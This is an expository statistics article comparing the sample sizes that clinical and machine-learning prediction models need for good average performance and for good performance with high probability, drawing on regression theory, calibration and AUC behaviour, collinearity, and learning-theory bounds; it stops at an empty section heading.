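# Estimator variance and the sample size needed for reliable model performance, with neural networks as the test case

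## What it means to guarantee a model's performance from a sample

A prediction model is a rule, fitted to data on past cases, that estimates an unknown outcome from known characteristics. In medicine, it might use a woman's age, blood pressure and smoking habits to estimate her chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. The rule may be a short regression formula or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Either way, its developers must decide how many cases to collect before fitting it. With too few, the model learns chance patterns that do not recur in new patients, which is called overfitting. An old rule of thumb is to collect ten patients with the outcome for every predictor. Newer methods calculate the sample size needed to meet a performance target, and most set that target for the performance the model will reach on average.

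That average is taken over all the samples the researchers might have drawn, but they will draw only one and fit one model to it. In *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish a sample large enough for good performance on average from one large enough for good performance with high probability. They conclude from this that models whose estimated parameters vary considerably with small changes in the data, such as deep neural networks, would need more data "to achieve good performance with certainty".

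They offer this as an implication and do not test it experimentally. Their case studies compare recommended sample sizes from various tools and published results. Machine learning models needed five to ten times as much data on average, but that figure pools several algorithms and criteria, and they did not measure how far the parameters moved.

The premise about neural networks is much older. Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the fitted predictors. He classed neural networks and decision trees as unstable, and nearest-neighbour prediction and ridge regression (linear regression with a limit on the size of the coefficients) as stable. His *Bagging Predictors* (1996) again classes neural networks as unstable and proposes averaging as a remedy. Breiman's definition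 concerns a model's predictions, whereas the newer claim starts from the values of its parameters.

### Performance as a random variable

A training sample Sₙ is n cases drawn at random from a population (clinical papers call it a "development sample"). A fitting procedure turns Sₙ into a model, and M(Sₙ) is that model's true performance, meaning how well it does over the whole population. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (Pavlou, Omar and Ambler, 2025) defines true performance as the value that a test score approaches as the test set grows without limit. M(Sₙ) is a fixed number once the model exists, but before the researchers collect the data it is a random variable, because Sₙ is random, and so it has a mean, a standard deviation and percentiles.

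Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, point out that different people care about different parts of this distribution. Someone about to deploy a model wants to know that model's error, while a researcher comparing algorithms wants the average error over training samples. Cross-validation, the standard check, repeatedly fits the model on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise of constant size, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error once the predictor values are given. The estimate therefore carries no information about whether the outcomes in this sample were lucky or unlucky. In that setting at least, a developer who wants protection against a bad draw must either collect fresh test data afterwards or choose a larger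 n beforehand.

### Two measures of performance

Much of the clinical evidence rests on two measures. The C-statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no outcomes, the C-statistic equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC depends only on how the model ranks people. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that dividing every estimated risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though patients in grave danger would then get risk estimates of 1% or less.

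The calibration slope detects one kind of error that the AUC misses. Analysts take new cases, convert each estimated risk p into log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), and fit a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on that number, called the model's "linear predictor". A slope of 1 means the estimates have the right spread. A slope below 1 means they are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, name a very flexible algorithm such as a neural network, fitted to too little data, as one cause. They also describe a model for coronary artery disease with a slope of 0.63 in new patients. If the slope were the only calibration error, an estimate of 90% from that model should have been about 80%, and an estimate of 10% about 20%.

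### The mean criterion and the assurance criterion

Let M* be the target. The two aims then become two rules for choosing n:

Mean criterion: the smallest n with E[M(Sₙ)] > M*

Assurance criterion: the smallest n with P(M(Sₙ) > M*) > δ

The expectation E and the probability P are both taken over possible training samples, and δ is often 0.8. An assurance of 80% means that the 20th percentile of performance meets the target M*. For example, if 100 research teams each train a model on their own sample of size n and 80 of the models beat M*, the 20 that miss it are the worst 20. Raising n until 80% of teams succeed is therefore the same as raising n until the 20th percentile passes M*.

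For a measure such as the calibration slope, which can be too high as well as too low, Pavlou and colleagues replace the single target with a range, such as 0.85 to 1.15, and choose n so that a model's value falls within it with a stated probability. The average is a particularly poor guide for such measures, because equal numbers of models with slopes of 0.7 and 1.3 would average the ideal value of 1 even though every model was outside the range.

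A method can meet the mean criterion and still fail the assurance criterion. Suppose two methods, at the same n, both have a mean AUC of 0.80 and the target is 0.79, so both meet the mean criterion. The first has a standard deviation of 0.01 across training samples and the second 0.04. If performance is normally distributed, the target lies one standard deviation below the mean for the first method, which reaches it with probability about 84%. For the second, the target lies only a quarter of a standard deviation below the mean, and the probability is about 60%. The 20th percentiles are roughly 0.792 and 0.766, so only the first method meets an 80% assurance criterion.

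With its mean held at 0.80, the variable method would need enough data to reduce its standard deviation from 0.04 to about 0.012. That takes about eleven times the data if the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a little over three times if it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The true figure would be lower, since more data normally raises the mean as well, but the rate at which spread shrinks still matters as much as its size at any one n. A larger spread can also help. If the target were 0.81, above both means, the variable method would succeed 40% of the time and the steadier one 16%. Variance is a handicap only when the required probability of success is above 50%.

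The normal curve is only a convenient approximation here. A fitted model can't exceed the best performance its class can attain, but an unlucky sample can leave it far below that limit. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of sample size on the stability of risk scores*, fitted 1,000 cardiovascular models to random samples of 1,434 women each. The median C-statistic was 0.857, with the 97.5th percentile only 0.007 higher and the 2.5th percentile 0.055 lower. A long lower tail also pulls down the mean, so the mean criterion depends partly on variance too, and an erratic method may need more data under either criterion.

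The claim about neural networks can therefore mean two things. The first is that an unstable model needs a larger sample than a stable one to reach the target with 80% probability. This could be true simply because the unstable model learns more slowly on average, in which case the distinction between the mean and assurance criteria adds nothing. The second is that instability widens the gap between the sample sizes the two criteria require. The assurance ratio measures this gap by dividing the sample size required under the assurance criterion by the size required under the mean criterion for the same target. A neural network that needs 50,000 cases under the mean criterion and 60,000 under the assurance criterion has a ratio of 1.2. A regression that needs 500 and 1,000 has a ratio of 2, even though it needs far fewer cases.

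### Reading sample sizes off a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against training sample size. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) distinguishes two kinds. The first uses a single training sample at each size and can stray far from typical behaviour. The second, the expected curve, averages over many samples at each size. The mean criterion picks the n at which the expected curve crosses the target. The assurance criterion uses a curve through the 20th percentiles, which normally lies below the expected curve and crosses the target at a larger n. The assurance ratio compares these two values of n.

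The ratio depends on the steepness of the curves as well as the distance between them. Suppose the 20th-percentile curve runs 0.01 AUC below the average. If each doubling of the data adds 0.01, one doubling closes the gap and the ratio is 2. If each doubling adds only 0.0025, closing the gap takes four doublings and the ratio is 16. In practice the gap would narrow as n grows, so these ratios are upper bounds. A modest spread can therefore require much more data if the target sits on the flat part of the curve, while a wide spread can require little extra if performance is still climbing fast.

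Both rules depend on more data improving performance. Viering and Loog review cases in which expected performance gets worse as n increases over some range. In such cases, a model could meet the target at the smallest passing n but miss it at a somewhat larger n.

### Where the variation comes from

Shamsutdinova and colleagues list four sources of randomness, and a larger training sample acts on them very differently.

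| Source | What varies | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | Whether a person with a given risk has the event | None on the limit it sets to prediction |
| Training sample | Which cases the model learns from | Reduces the variation |
| Seed | Random choices made during fitting | Does not fully remove the variation |
| Finite test set | Which cases determine the score | None, if the test set is separate |

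Outcome noise affects a model's performance in two ways. First, two patients with identical characteristics and a true risk of 30% may have different outcomes, and no model can predict which of them will fall ill. Second, the outcomes used to train the model contain the same noise, which is one reason training samples differ. More training data averages out the second effect but does not reduce the first.

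Training a neural network involves random choices, which are fixed by a number called the seed. A network passes its inputs through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed non-linear function. The weights are the parameters. Training starts from random weights, goes through the data in small batches in random order, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) lists other sources of randomness, including dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which randomly alters the inputs. Two training runs on the same data with different seeds therefore end at different weights, whereas an ordinary logistic regression normally returns the same single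 best fit every time. For a network, the probability in the assurance criterion therefore has to be taken over seeds as well as samples. Averaging several trained networks reduces the variation due to the seed.

M(Sₙ) is performance over the whole population, so the criterion should not include noise from a finite test set. This noise is easy to mistake for variation in M(Sₙ). In the neural network benchmarks of Bouthillier and colleagues, the limited size of the test sets explained most of the variation in scores that came from resampling the data.

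### From unstable parameters to unreliable performance

The claim about neural networks concerns parameters, but a sample size calculation concerns performance, which depends on the parameters through the model's predictions. Parameter instability is how much the fitted parameters change when the training sample changes. Prediction instability is how much the predictions for given individuals change between refitted models, and performance spread is how much those models' true performance varies. Two models of the same form with identical parameters make identical predictions, and models with identical predictions perform identically. Performance therefore cannot vary unless predictions do, and predictions cannot vary unless parameters do. The claim relies on the converse, that a change in parameters changes the predictions and a change in predictions changes performance, and either of these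 can fail.

A model's parameters can change without changing its predictions. For example, swapping two units in the same layer of a neural network, along with all their connections, rearranges many weights but doesn't change the function the network computes. Something similar happens with decision trees, which predict through a series of branching questions. In *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, Turney describes factory engineers who used decision trees to find the causes of low yield. New batches of data from the same process produced radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them even when Turney and his colleagues could show that the trees were accurate. One cause is strong correlation between two measurements. A tiny difference between batches then determines which measurement the algorithm picks, but the resulting trees make much the same predictions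 except in the rare cases where the two measurements don't rise and fall together. Turney therefore preferred to compare trees on artificial inputs without the correlation, so how unstable the predictions appear depends on the inputs used for the comparison.

Individual predictions can also vary widely between models with nearly the same performance. When Pate and colleagues raised the sample size to 10,000 women, the middle 95% of their 1,000 models had C-statistics between 0.865 and 0.868. But for a woman whose risk was 9–10% according to a model fitted to the whole population of 1.87 million, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 1,000 models' estimates were typically 5.2 percentage points apart. Those estimates fell around the 10% threshold at which British guidelines make patients eligible for statins. This variation barely affects the C-statistic, which depends on how many pairs of women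 are correctly ordered by risk, because most pairs differ by enough that a shift of a few points does not reverse their order. These models would therefore easily meet an assurance criterion based on the C-statistic, though a patient might reasonably want one based on how much her own estimated risk varies.

With small samples, the instability does affect performance. In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) simulated a population with one real predictor and ten irrelevant ones, and fitted 1,000 penalised logistic regressions to samples of 100 people each. For one individual with a true risk of about 0.5, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. Calibration over the population also varied substantially, so any one model could be badly miscalibrated in new patients. These regressions had at most eleven predictors,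 so severe instability can occur without a neural network.

The stronger reading of the claim holds for neural networks only if differences in their weights from one sample to the next change their predictions, and those changes alter performance over the whole population. The resulting spread in performance must also be wide enough, given the slope of the learning curve near the target, to raise the assurance ratio above that of a more stable model.

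## Theory for models with a fixed number of parameters

For a regression with a fixed list of predictors, statistical theory has a formula for each link between unstable parameters and unreliable performance. Performance is measured by loss, a penalty for poor predictions. For a model that estimates probabilities, the usual penalty is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. A fitted model's excess loss is its loss over the whole population minus the lowest loss its model class can reach. An excess log loss of 0.01 means that the model typically gives the actual outcome a probability about 1% lower than the best model in its class does, such as 0.495 instead of 0.5.

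### From parameter error to excess loss

Let θ* be the parameter values that minimise the loss over the population, and θ̂ the fitted values, which minimise the average loss on a sample of n cases. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation*, summarise the classical argument, which assumes that the loss is smooth with a single well-defined minimum, and that n grows while the number of parameters, p, stays fixed.

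The argument begins with the size of the parameter error. At θ* the population loss is level, with zero slope in every direction. The sample loss usually has a small slope there, because the sample differs from the population. That slope is an average of n independent contributions, one per case, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal, with a variance proportional to 1/n. The fitted values lie where the sample slope is zero. If the loss curves sharply, that point is close to θ*, and if the loss is shallow, it can be far away. The result is:

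θ̂ − θ* is approximately normal, with mean 0 and covariance V/n, where V = H⁻¹GH⁻¹

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the population loss at θ*, and G is the covariance of the gradient of the loss on a single case. Neither depends on n, so quadrupling the data halves the typical error in each parameter.

The next step is the cost of that error. Since the population loss is level at θ*, small errors cost very little, and the cost grows with their square:

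excess loss ≈ ½ (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ*)

With one parameter, this is half the curvature times the squared error. The squared error averages V/n, so the mean excess loss is HV/(2n). With p parameters, the same calculation gives:

mean excess loss ≈ tr(HV)/(2n)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because V appears in this formula, parameter variance already worsens average performance. A developer who uses the mean criterion will therefore collect more data for a model with more variable parameters, provided that they vary in directions where the loss curves. The mean leaves out the performance spread.

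The formula is simpler for a correctly specified model fitted by maximum likelihood. Correctly specified means that the model class contains the true probabilities, and maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. G then equals H, so V is the inverse of H. The loss is steepest in the directions that the data determine best, and the two effects cancel. HV is therefore the identity matrix, its trace is p, and the mean excess loss is p/(2n). Performance depends on the number of parameters but not on how much each one varies. The excess loss multiplied by 2n follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of p squared independent standard normal variables.

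### The extra data that assurance requires

Suppose the target is an excess loss of at most 0.01. The mean criterion requires p/(2n) = 0.01, so n = 50p. The assurance criterion requires the 80th percentile of the excess loss to equal 0.01, so n is the 80th percentile of the chi-square distribution divided by 0.02.

| Parameters | n, mean criterion | n, 80% assurance | Assurance ratio at 80% | Assurance ratio at 95% |
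|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 82 | 1.64 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 500 | 672 | 1.34 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 5,583 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,872 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

With 10 parameters and 500 cases, about 56% of training samples produce a model that meets the target, and another 172 cases raise this to 80%. With 100 parameters, reaching 80% takes 583 extra cases, but these are only 12% of the total.

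The ratio falls as p grows because independent errors average out. A sample may produce large errors in some of 100 directions, but it is very unlikely to do so in most of them. A chi-square variable with p degrees of freedom has mean p and standard deviation √(2p), so its standard deviation is 45% of the mean when p is 10 and 14% when p is 100. The 80% assurance ratio is therefore roughly 1 + 0.84√(2/p). It doesn't depend on the target, since halving the permitted excess loss doubles both sample sizes.

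*Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) gives a simpler upper limit. For large n, the excess loss stays below (√p + √(2 log(1/q)))²/(2n) except with probability q. Sample sizes based on this limit are larger than necessary, but the 80% assurance ratio again falls as p rises, from about 2.5 for 10 parameters to about 1.4 for 100.

For correctly specified models, then, adding parameters increases the amount of data needed under both criteria but narrows the proportional gap between the two amounts. This supports the weaker reading of the claim about unstable models, that they need more data, but is evidence against the stronger reading, that instability widens the gap.

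### When a few directions dominate

The averaging works only if many directions contribute similar amounts to the excess loss. In general, 2n times the excess loss is a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, and the weights are the eigenvalues of HV, one for each independent direction of error. If the weights are λ₁ to λₚ, the standard deviation of the sum relative to its mean is √(2/k), where

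k = (λ₁ + … + λₚ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²)

The number k is the effective number of directions. It equals p when all the weights are equal and is close to 1 when one weight dominates. For example, suppose a model has 100 parameters and its weights sum to 100, with 90 of that in a single direction. The mean criterion still requires 5,000 cases for an excess loss of 0.01. The assurance criterion requires about 7,900, a ratio of 1.58 instead of 1.12, because the other directions do little to offset a large chance error in the dominant one.

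In a correctly specified likelihood model, every weight is 1. The weights can be unequal when the model class does not contain the truth, or when analysts judge a model by a different loss from the one they used to fit it. Misspecification does not always make them unequal, though. Ostrovskii and Bach mention a model that estimates only the mean of normally distributed data and wrongly assumes a variance of 1. If the variance is really 4, then tr(HV) is 4 and the model needs four times as much data as a correctly specified model with one parameter. The assurance ratio stays at 1.64 because there is still only one direction.

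In logistic regression, misspecification can increase the excess loss from an unlucky sample. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) measures signal strength by B, the length of the best coefficient vector when the predictors are uncorrelated and have variance 1 (with a minimum of about 2.7). If the model is correct and the predictors are normally distributed, the excess loss is at most of order (p + log(1/q))/n, except with probability q. If the model is wrong, the bound rises to order (p + B log(1/q))/n, apart from powers of log B. Chardon and colleagues proved that no analysis can remove the extra factor of B in general. With a strong signal and few parameters, the B log(1/q) term can exceed p, and the spread in excess loss between samples then no longer averages out.

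### How large n must be for the formulas to hold

All these formulas describe the limit as n grows, but for linear regression they can be compared with an exact result. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, considers the excess squared prediction error, which for normal noise of variance σ² is 2σ² times the excess log loss. The large-sample formula puts its mean at σ²p/n. If the linear model is correct and the predictors are normally distributed, the exact mean is σ²p/(n − p − 1). The target used above then requires 511 cases for 10 parameters and 5,101 for 100, compared with 500 and 5,000 under the approximation. The approximation is much worse for small samples. With 10 parameters and 21 cases, the exact mean is σ², more than double the approximate value. Normal predictors are close to the best case, since Mourtada proved that, for any distribution of the predictors,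 no method can guarantee a mean below σ²p/(n − p + 1).

In logistic regression, the fitted model may not exist. If a weighted sum of the predictors perfectly separates people with the outcome from those without it, larger coefficients always fit the sample better, so no finite coefficients are best. Chardon and colleagues showed that, for a correct model with normal predictors, n must be at least of order B(p + log(1/q)) for the estimate to exist with probability 1 − q. A sample size of this order is also enough to reduce the excess loss to the level that large-sample theory predicts.

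That agreement is special to logistic regression. Lerasle and Roche (2026), in *Finite sample behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the Poisson model*, studied Poisson regression, which predicts counts such as the number of hospital visits. The estimate exists once n is of order p, but the excess loss reaches order p/n only when n is of order p times e raised to the squared length of the coefficient vector. For a vector of length 2, that multiplier is about 55. Between the two thresholds, the software returns an estimate but the model performs worse than the standard formula predicts, so a developer who relied on the formula would collect too little data under either criterion.

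Separation also shows a weakness of the mean as a summary of excess loss. Chardon and colleagues count the excess loss as infinite when the sample is separated, and a sample of any finite size has some chance of being separated. By this convention, the mean excess loss of ordinary logistic regression is infinite at every n, even when separation is so rare that the 80th percentile is close to its chi-square value. The p/(2n) formula needs extra conditions to rule out these rare infinite losses. Pavlou and colleagues use the median instead of the mean in their simulations for a similar reason, to keep extreme outliers from distorting the result.

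### Why the calibration slope varies more than the AUC

The spread also depends on the performance measure the developers choose. Excess loss is a second-order measure. Because θ* minimises the loss, a small parameter error ε changes the loss by an amount proportional to ε². Since ε is of order 1/√n, the mean and standard deviation of the excess loss both shrink as 1/n. A first-order measure changes in proportion to ε and can move in either direction. Its positive and negative errors largely cancel on average, so its mean is off by an amount of order 1/n, but its standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n.

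The calibration slope is a first-order measure. In a logistic regression with one predictor whose true coefficient is 1, if a sample gives an estimate of 1.1, the predictions are too extreme and the slope in the population is 1/1.1, or 0.91. If another sample gives an estimate of 0.9, the slope is 1.11. Both models have the same AUC because they rank people in the same order.

With several predictors, errors in their relative weights change the ranking. But ranking people by their true risk gives the highest AUC achievable with those predictors, so small errors in the weights lower the AUC in proportion to the square of the error. For example, suppose the predictors are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with equal variances. If the fitted coefficient vector points 6 degrees away from the true one, the correlation between fitted and true scores drops by 0.55%. At 12 degrees it drops by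 2.2%, four times as much. This argument requires a correctly specified model. If the model is misspecified, the coefficients that minimise the log loss may not maximise the AUC, and part of the change in AUC is then proportional to the error itself.

Formulas from Pavlou and colleagues give the two rates for the calibration slope. Its mean is roughly 1 − p/D, where D is the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much the predictors improve the fit and grows in proportion to n. Its variance is of order 1/n. For an outcome that affects 10% of people and a C-statistic of 0.7, a model with a mean slope of 0.9 has a standard deviation of about 0.13 if it needed 1,000 cases to reach that mean, and about 0.07 if it needed 4,000. The second model would have about four times as many predictors. Models with few predictors reach the target mean with small samples, but the slope still varies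 widely at those sizes.

When the predictors are fairly weak, the standard deviation of the slope is close to 1/√D, which allows a rough calculation of the assurance ratio. If the slope must be at least 0.9, 80% assurance with 10 predictors takes a little over twice as much data as the mean criterion, compared with 1.34 times for excess loss. With 100 predictors, the ratio for the slope is about 1.3. The ratio is highest for models with few parameters, as simulations also find. Unlike the ratio for excess loss, it also depends on the target. Raising the required slope to 0.95 increases the ratio for 10 predictors to about 3, because the shortfall in the mean shrinks faster than the spread as n grows, leaving the spread as the main obstacle to meeting a strict target.

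### Unstable coefficients with stable predictions

The formula tr(HV)/(2n) allows V to be very large without any loss of performance, provided that H is small in the same directions. Two strongly correlated predictors in a linear regression show how. Let x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, as two laboratory tests for the same substance might. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, derive the variance of each coefficient as

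(σ²/n) × 1/(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of one predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. The second factor is the variance inflation factor. Here R² is 0.99², or 0.9801, so the factor is about 50.

The effect on predictions is easier to see if the same regression uses the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ as its predictors. The sum has variance 3.98 and the difference has variance 0.02. Because people hardly differ in x₁ − x₂, its coefficient is estimated imprecisely, with variance 50σ²/n. But an error in this coefficient has little effect on predictions, because it is multiplied by a difference that is nearly always close to zero. Its contribution to the mean squared prediction error is 50σ²/n × 0.02, which is σ²/n. The sum contributes σ²/(3.98n) × 3.98, which is also σ²/n. The total is 2σ²/n, the same as for two uncorrelated predictors.

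A sample that makes the first original coefficient too high makes the second too low by almost the same amount, and the errors cancel for nearly everyone. Mourtada notes that replacing the predictors with invertible combinations of them, such as sums and differences, doesn't change the set of linear functions. Least squares therefore picks the same function either way, and the whole distribution of excess prediction error is unchanged, even in finite samples. The correlation multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 50 but affects neither the mean criterion nor the assurance criterion.

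Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. They predicted that temperature from 81 features of each material's chemical composition. Many of the features were nearly redundant, and one had a variance inflation factor of around 10,000. Across 500 bootstrap samples of 810 materials each, drawn with replacement from the data, the standard deviations of the weights were comparable to their means or larger. The predictions were still good, with only slight overfitting. A ridge penalty made the weights far more stable but improved performance on test data only slightly, so most of the variation in the weights had little effect on accuracy.

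If researchers want the coefficient itself, for example to estimate the effect of a treatment, the instability does mean they need more data. In *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026) simulated 1,000 datasets for each combination of sample size and correlation, with a true coefficient of 2. At a variance inflation factor of 50, the average error in the coefficient was 0.99 with 100 cases and 0.03 with 100,000. With 1,000 cases and uncorrelated predictors, the 95% confidence interval lay entirely within 0.189 of the true value 80% of the time. With the same sample size and an inflation factor of 3, it never did. With 50,000 cases, the proportion remained high even at a factor of 50.

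The cancellation depends on the correlation holding wherever the model is used. If a hospital applied the model to patients in whom x₁ and x₂ were uncorrelated, the mean excess error would be about 100σ²/n, 50 times as high. Even in the original population, the guarantee applies only to the average error. The variance of the prediction is about σ²/n for a person with x₁ = x₂ = 1, but 200σ²/n for a rare person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.

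Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, present a planning method for logistic regression. It calculates the expected uncertainty in each person's estimated risk from that person's predictor values and the sample size. In their example of a model for acute kidney injury, standard criteria based on the whole population require at least 511 patients. They calculated that with 795 patients, the 95% uncertainty intervals would average 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 for Asian patients.

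## Guarantees that assume little about the model or the data

The formulas for regression assume a smooth loss with a single minimum and a number of parameters that stays fixed as the sample grows. Deep neural networks usually break both assumptions. Learning theory offers guarantees under two weaker conditions: the training cases are independent draws from one population, and the loss on any case lies within fixed limits, here 0 and 1. Because these guarantees must hold even for the least favourable population, the sample sizes they give are often far too large for planning. They are more useful for showing when instability can make performance unreliable and how large the effect can be.

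### What the average alone guarantees

Let R(Sₙ) be the true loss of the model fitted to the sample Sₙ. Learning theorists give two kinds of guarantee for it:

Expected error: E[R(Sₙ)] ≤ ε

Probably approximately correct (PAC): P(R(Sₙ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − q

The expected-error bound corresponds to the mean criterion, and the PAC guarantee corresponds to the assurance criterion. The accepted probability of failure is q, usually written as δ elsewhere, so 80% assurance means q = 0.2.

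Markov's inequality gives a PAC guarantee when only the mean is known. A nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/q times its mean with probability at most q. For example, at most a fifth of models can have more than five times the average error. If more did, those models alone would account for more than the whole average.

This limits the assurance ratio, however unstable the model is. If the mean excess loss is proportional to 1/n, using five times the data that the mean criterion requires reduces the mean to a fifth of the target, and at least 80% of models then meet the target. The ratio is therefore at most 5 for 80% assurance and at most 20 for 95%. If the mean excess loss shrinks only as 1/√n, the limits are 25 and 400. Correctly specified regressions have much lower ratios, at most 1.64 for 80% assurance.

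### A method that is optimal only on average

Some methods come close to Markov's limit. One is the one-inclusion graph algorithm, which works with a class of yes-or-no rules, one of which labels every case correctly. The VC dimension d measures the richness of the class as the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. To predict a new case, the algorithm lists every way in which the rules can label the n training inputs and the new input. It draws an edge between any two labellings that differ on a single input and gives each edge a direction. The known training labels rule out all but one or two labellings. If two remain, an edge joins them, and the algorithm predicts with the labelling that the edge points to.

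The designer directs the edges in advance so that no labelling has more than d edges pointing away from it. The algorithm would therefore make at most d mistakes in total if it predicted the label of each of the n + 1 inputs in turn from the other n labels. The new case is equally likely to be any of these inputs, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1), which is almost the best any method can achieve.

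Manfred Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm also achieves the best possible PAC guarantee, an error of order (d + log(1/q))/n. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues disproved this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) by choosing edge directions that concentrate the mistakes in a few training samples. In their simplest example, the population consists of 2n equally common inputs, each rule answers "yes" to at most one input, and the correct answer is always "no". They number the inputs and select the training samples whose sum has a particular remainder when divided by 2n + 1. Swapping one input for another always changes the remainder, so no two of these samples are one swap apart. After any of these samples, the algorithm can therefore answer "yes" to every unseen input without breaking the limit on edges.

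If the n training inputs are all different, at least one sample in 2n + 1 is of this bad kind and produces a model that is wrong on half the population. Every other sample produces a perfect model. More generally, for most classes of practical interest, Aden-Ali and colleagues constructed versions whose error is at least of order d/(nq) with probability at least q, which is the largest error Markov's inequality allows, up to a constant factor.

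These failures are rare, however. For d = 1, the proof requires q to be below about 1 in 600, so it does not show that the algorithm is unreliable at 80% assurance. A later paper by the same team, *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (2023), removes even the rare failures by combining predictors trained on growing portions of the data, from the first quarter up to nearly all of it. The combined predictor's error is at most 9.64(d + ln(2/q))/n with probability 1 − q. For d = 10 and a target error of 1%, the expected-error bound requires about 1,000 cases, and the PAC guarantees require the following numbers:

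| Guarantee | 80% assurance | 95% assurance | 99% assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single predictor, by Markov's inequality | 5,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Combined predictor | 11,900 | 13,200 | 14,700 |

At 80% assurance, Markov's inequality gives the smaller required sample size. The combined predictor needs fewer samples only above about 92% assurance, where its requirement barely increases while the one from Markov's inequality rises steeply.

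*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) shows that combining three models is enough for the error to shrink at the best possible rate as the sample grows. The method splits the data into three parts, fits a model to each part using any rule that makes no training errors, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the independently trained models are wrong. The error bound has a constant of 10 million, so it describes how the error shrinks but gives no usable sample size.

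### From stability to performance spread

In the one-inclusion example, swapping a single training input can turn a perfect model into one that is wrong half the time. Uniform stability limits such jumps. A method has uniform stability β if replacing any one training case, in any sample, changes the loss on any input by at most β. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) instead defines β by removing a case, and under that definition replacing one can change the loss by up to 2β.

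True loss is an average over inputs. If no input's loss changes by more than β, the average can't either:

|R(S) − R(S⁽ⁱ⁾)| ≤ β

where S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sample S with case i replaced by a fresh draw. The Efron–Stein inequality turns these single replacements into a limit on the variance over whole samples:

Var(R(S)) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[(R(S) − R(S⁽ⁱ⁾))²] ≤ nβ²/2

McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability of an unusually bad model:

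P(R(S) − E[R(S)] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(nβ²))

Setting the right-hand side equal to q and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − q, the true loss is no more than β√(n ln(1/q)/2) above its mean. For 10,000 cases and 80% assurance, this allowance is about 0.009 if β = 1/n. If β = 1/√n, it is about 0.9, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. The allowance shrinks as the sample grows only if β falls faster than 1/√n.

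Suppose a method's mean excess loss is 100/n and the target is 0.02. The mean criterion requires 5,000 cases. For 80% assurance, Markov's inequality requires 25,000 cases, while McDiarmid's requires about 9,300 if β = 1/n. With a stricter target of 0.002, the mean criterion requires 50,000 cases, Markov's inequality 250,000 and McDiarmid's about 293,000. The allowance that McDiarmid's inequality adds to the mean dominates when the target is strict, because it shrinks only as 1/√n while the mean excess loss shrinks as 1/n.

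For a regression with a fixed number of parameters, this rate is too pessimistic, because the standard deviation of excess loss shrinks as 1/n. Replacing one case moves the fitted parameters by an amount of order 1/n, and the loss on a particular person can change by as much. But the population loss is nearly level around its minimum, so increases for some people almost cancel decreases for others, and the population loss changes only by an amount of order 1/n^1.5. With this smaller change, the Efron–Stein inequality gives the correct 1/n rate for the standard deviation. Uniform stability does not account for this cancellation because it measures the largest change in loss for any one input.

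### Why the better-known stability bounds do not limit the spread

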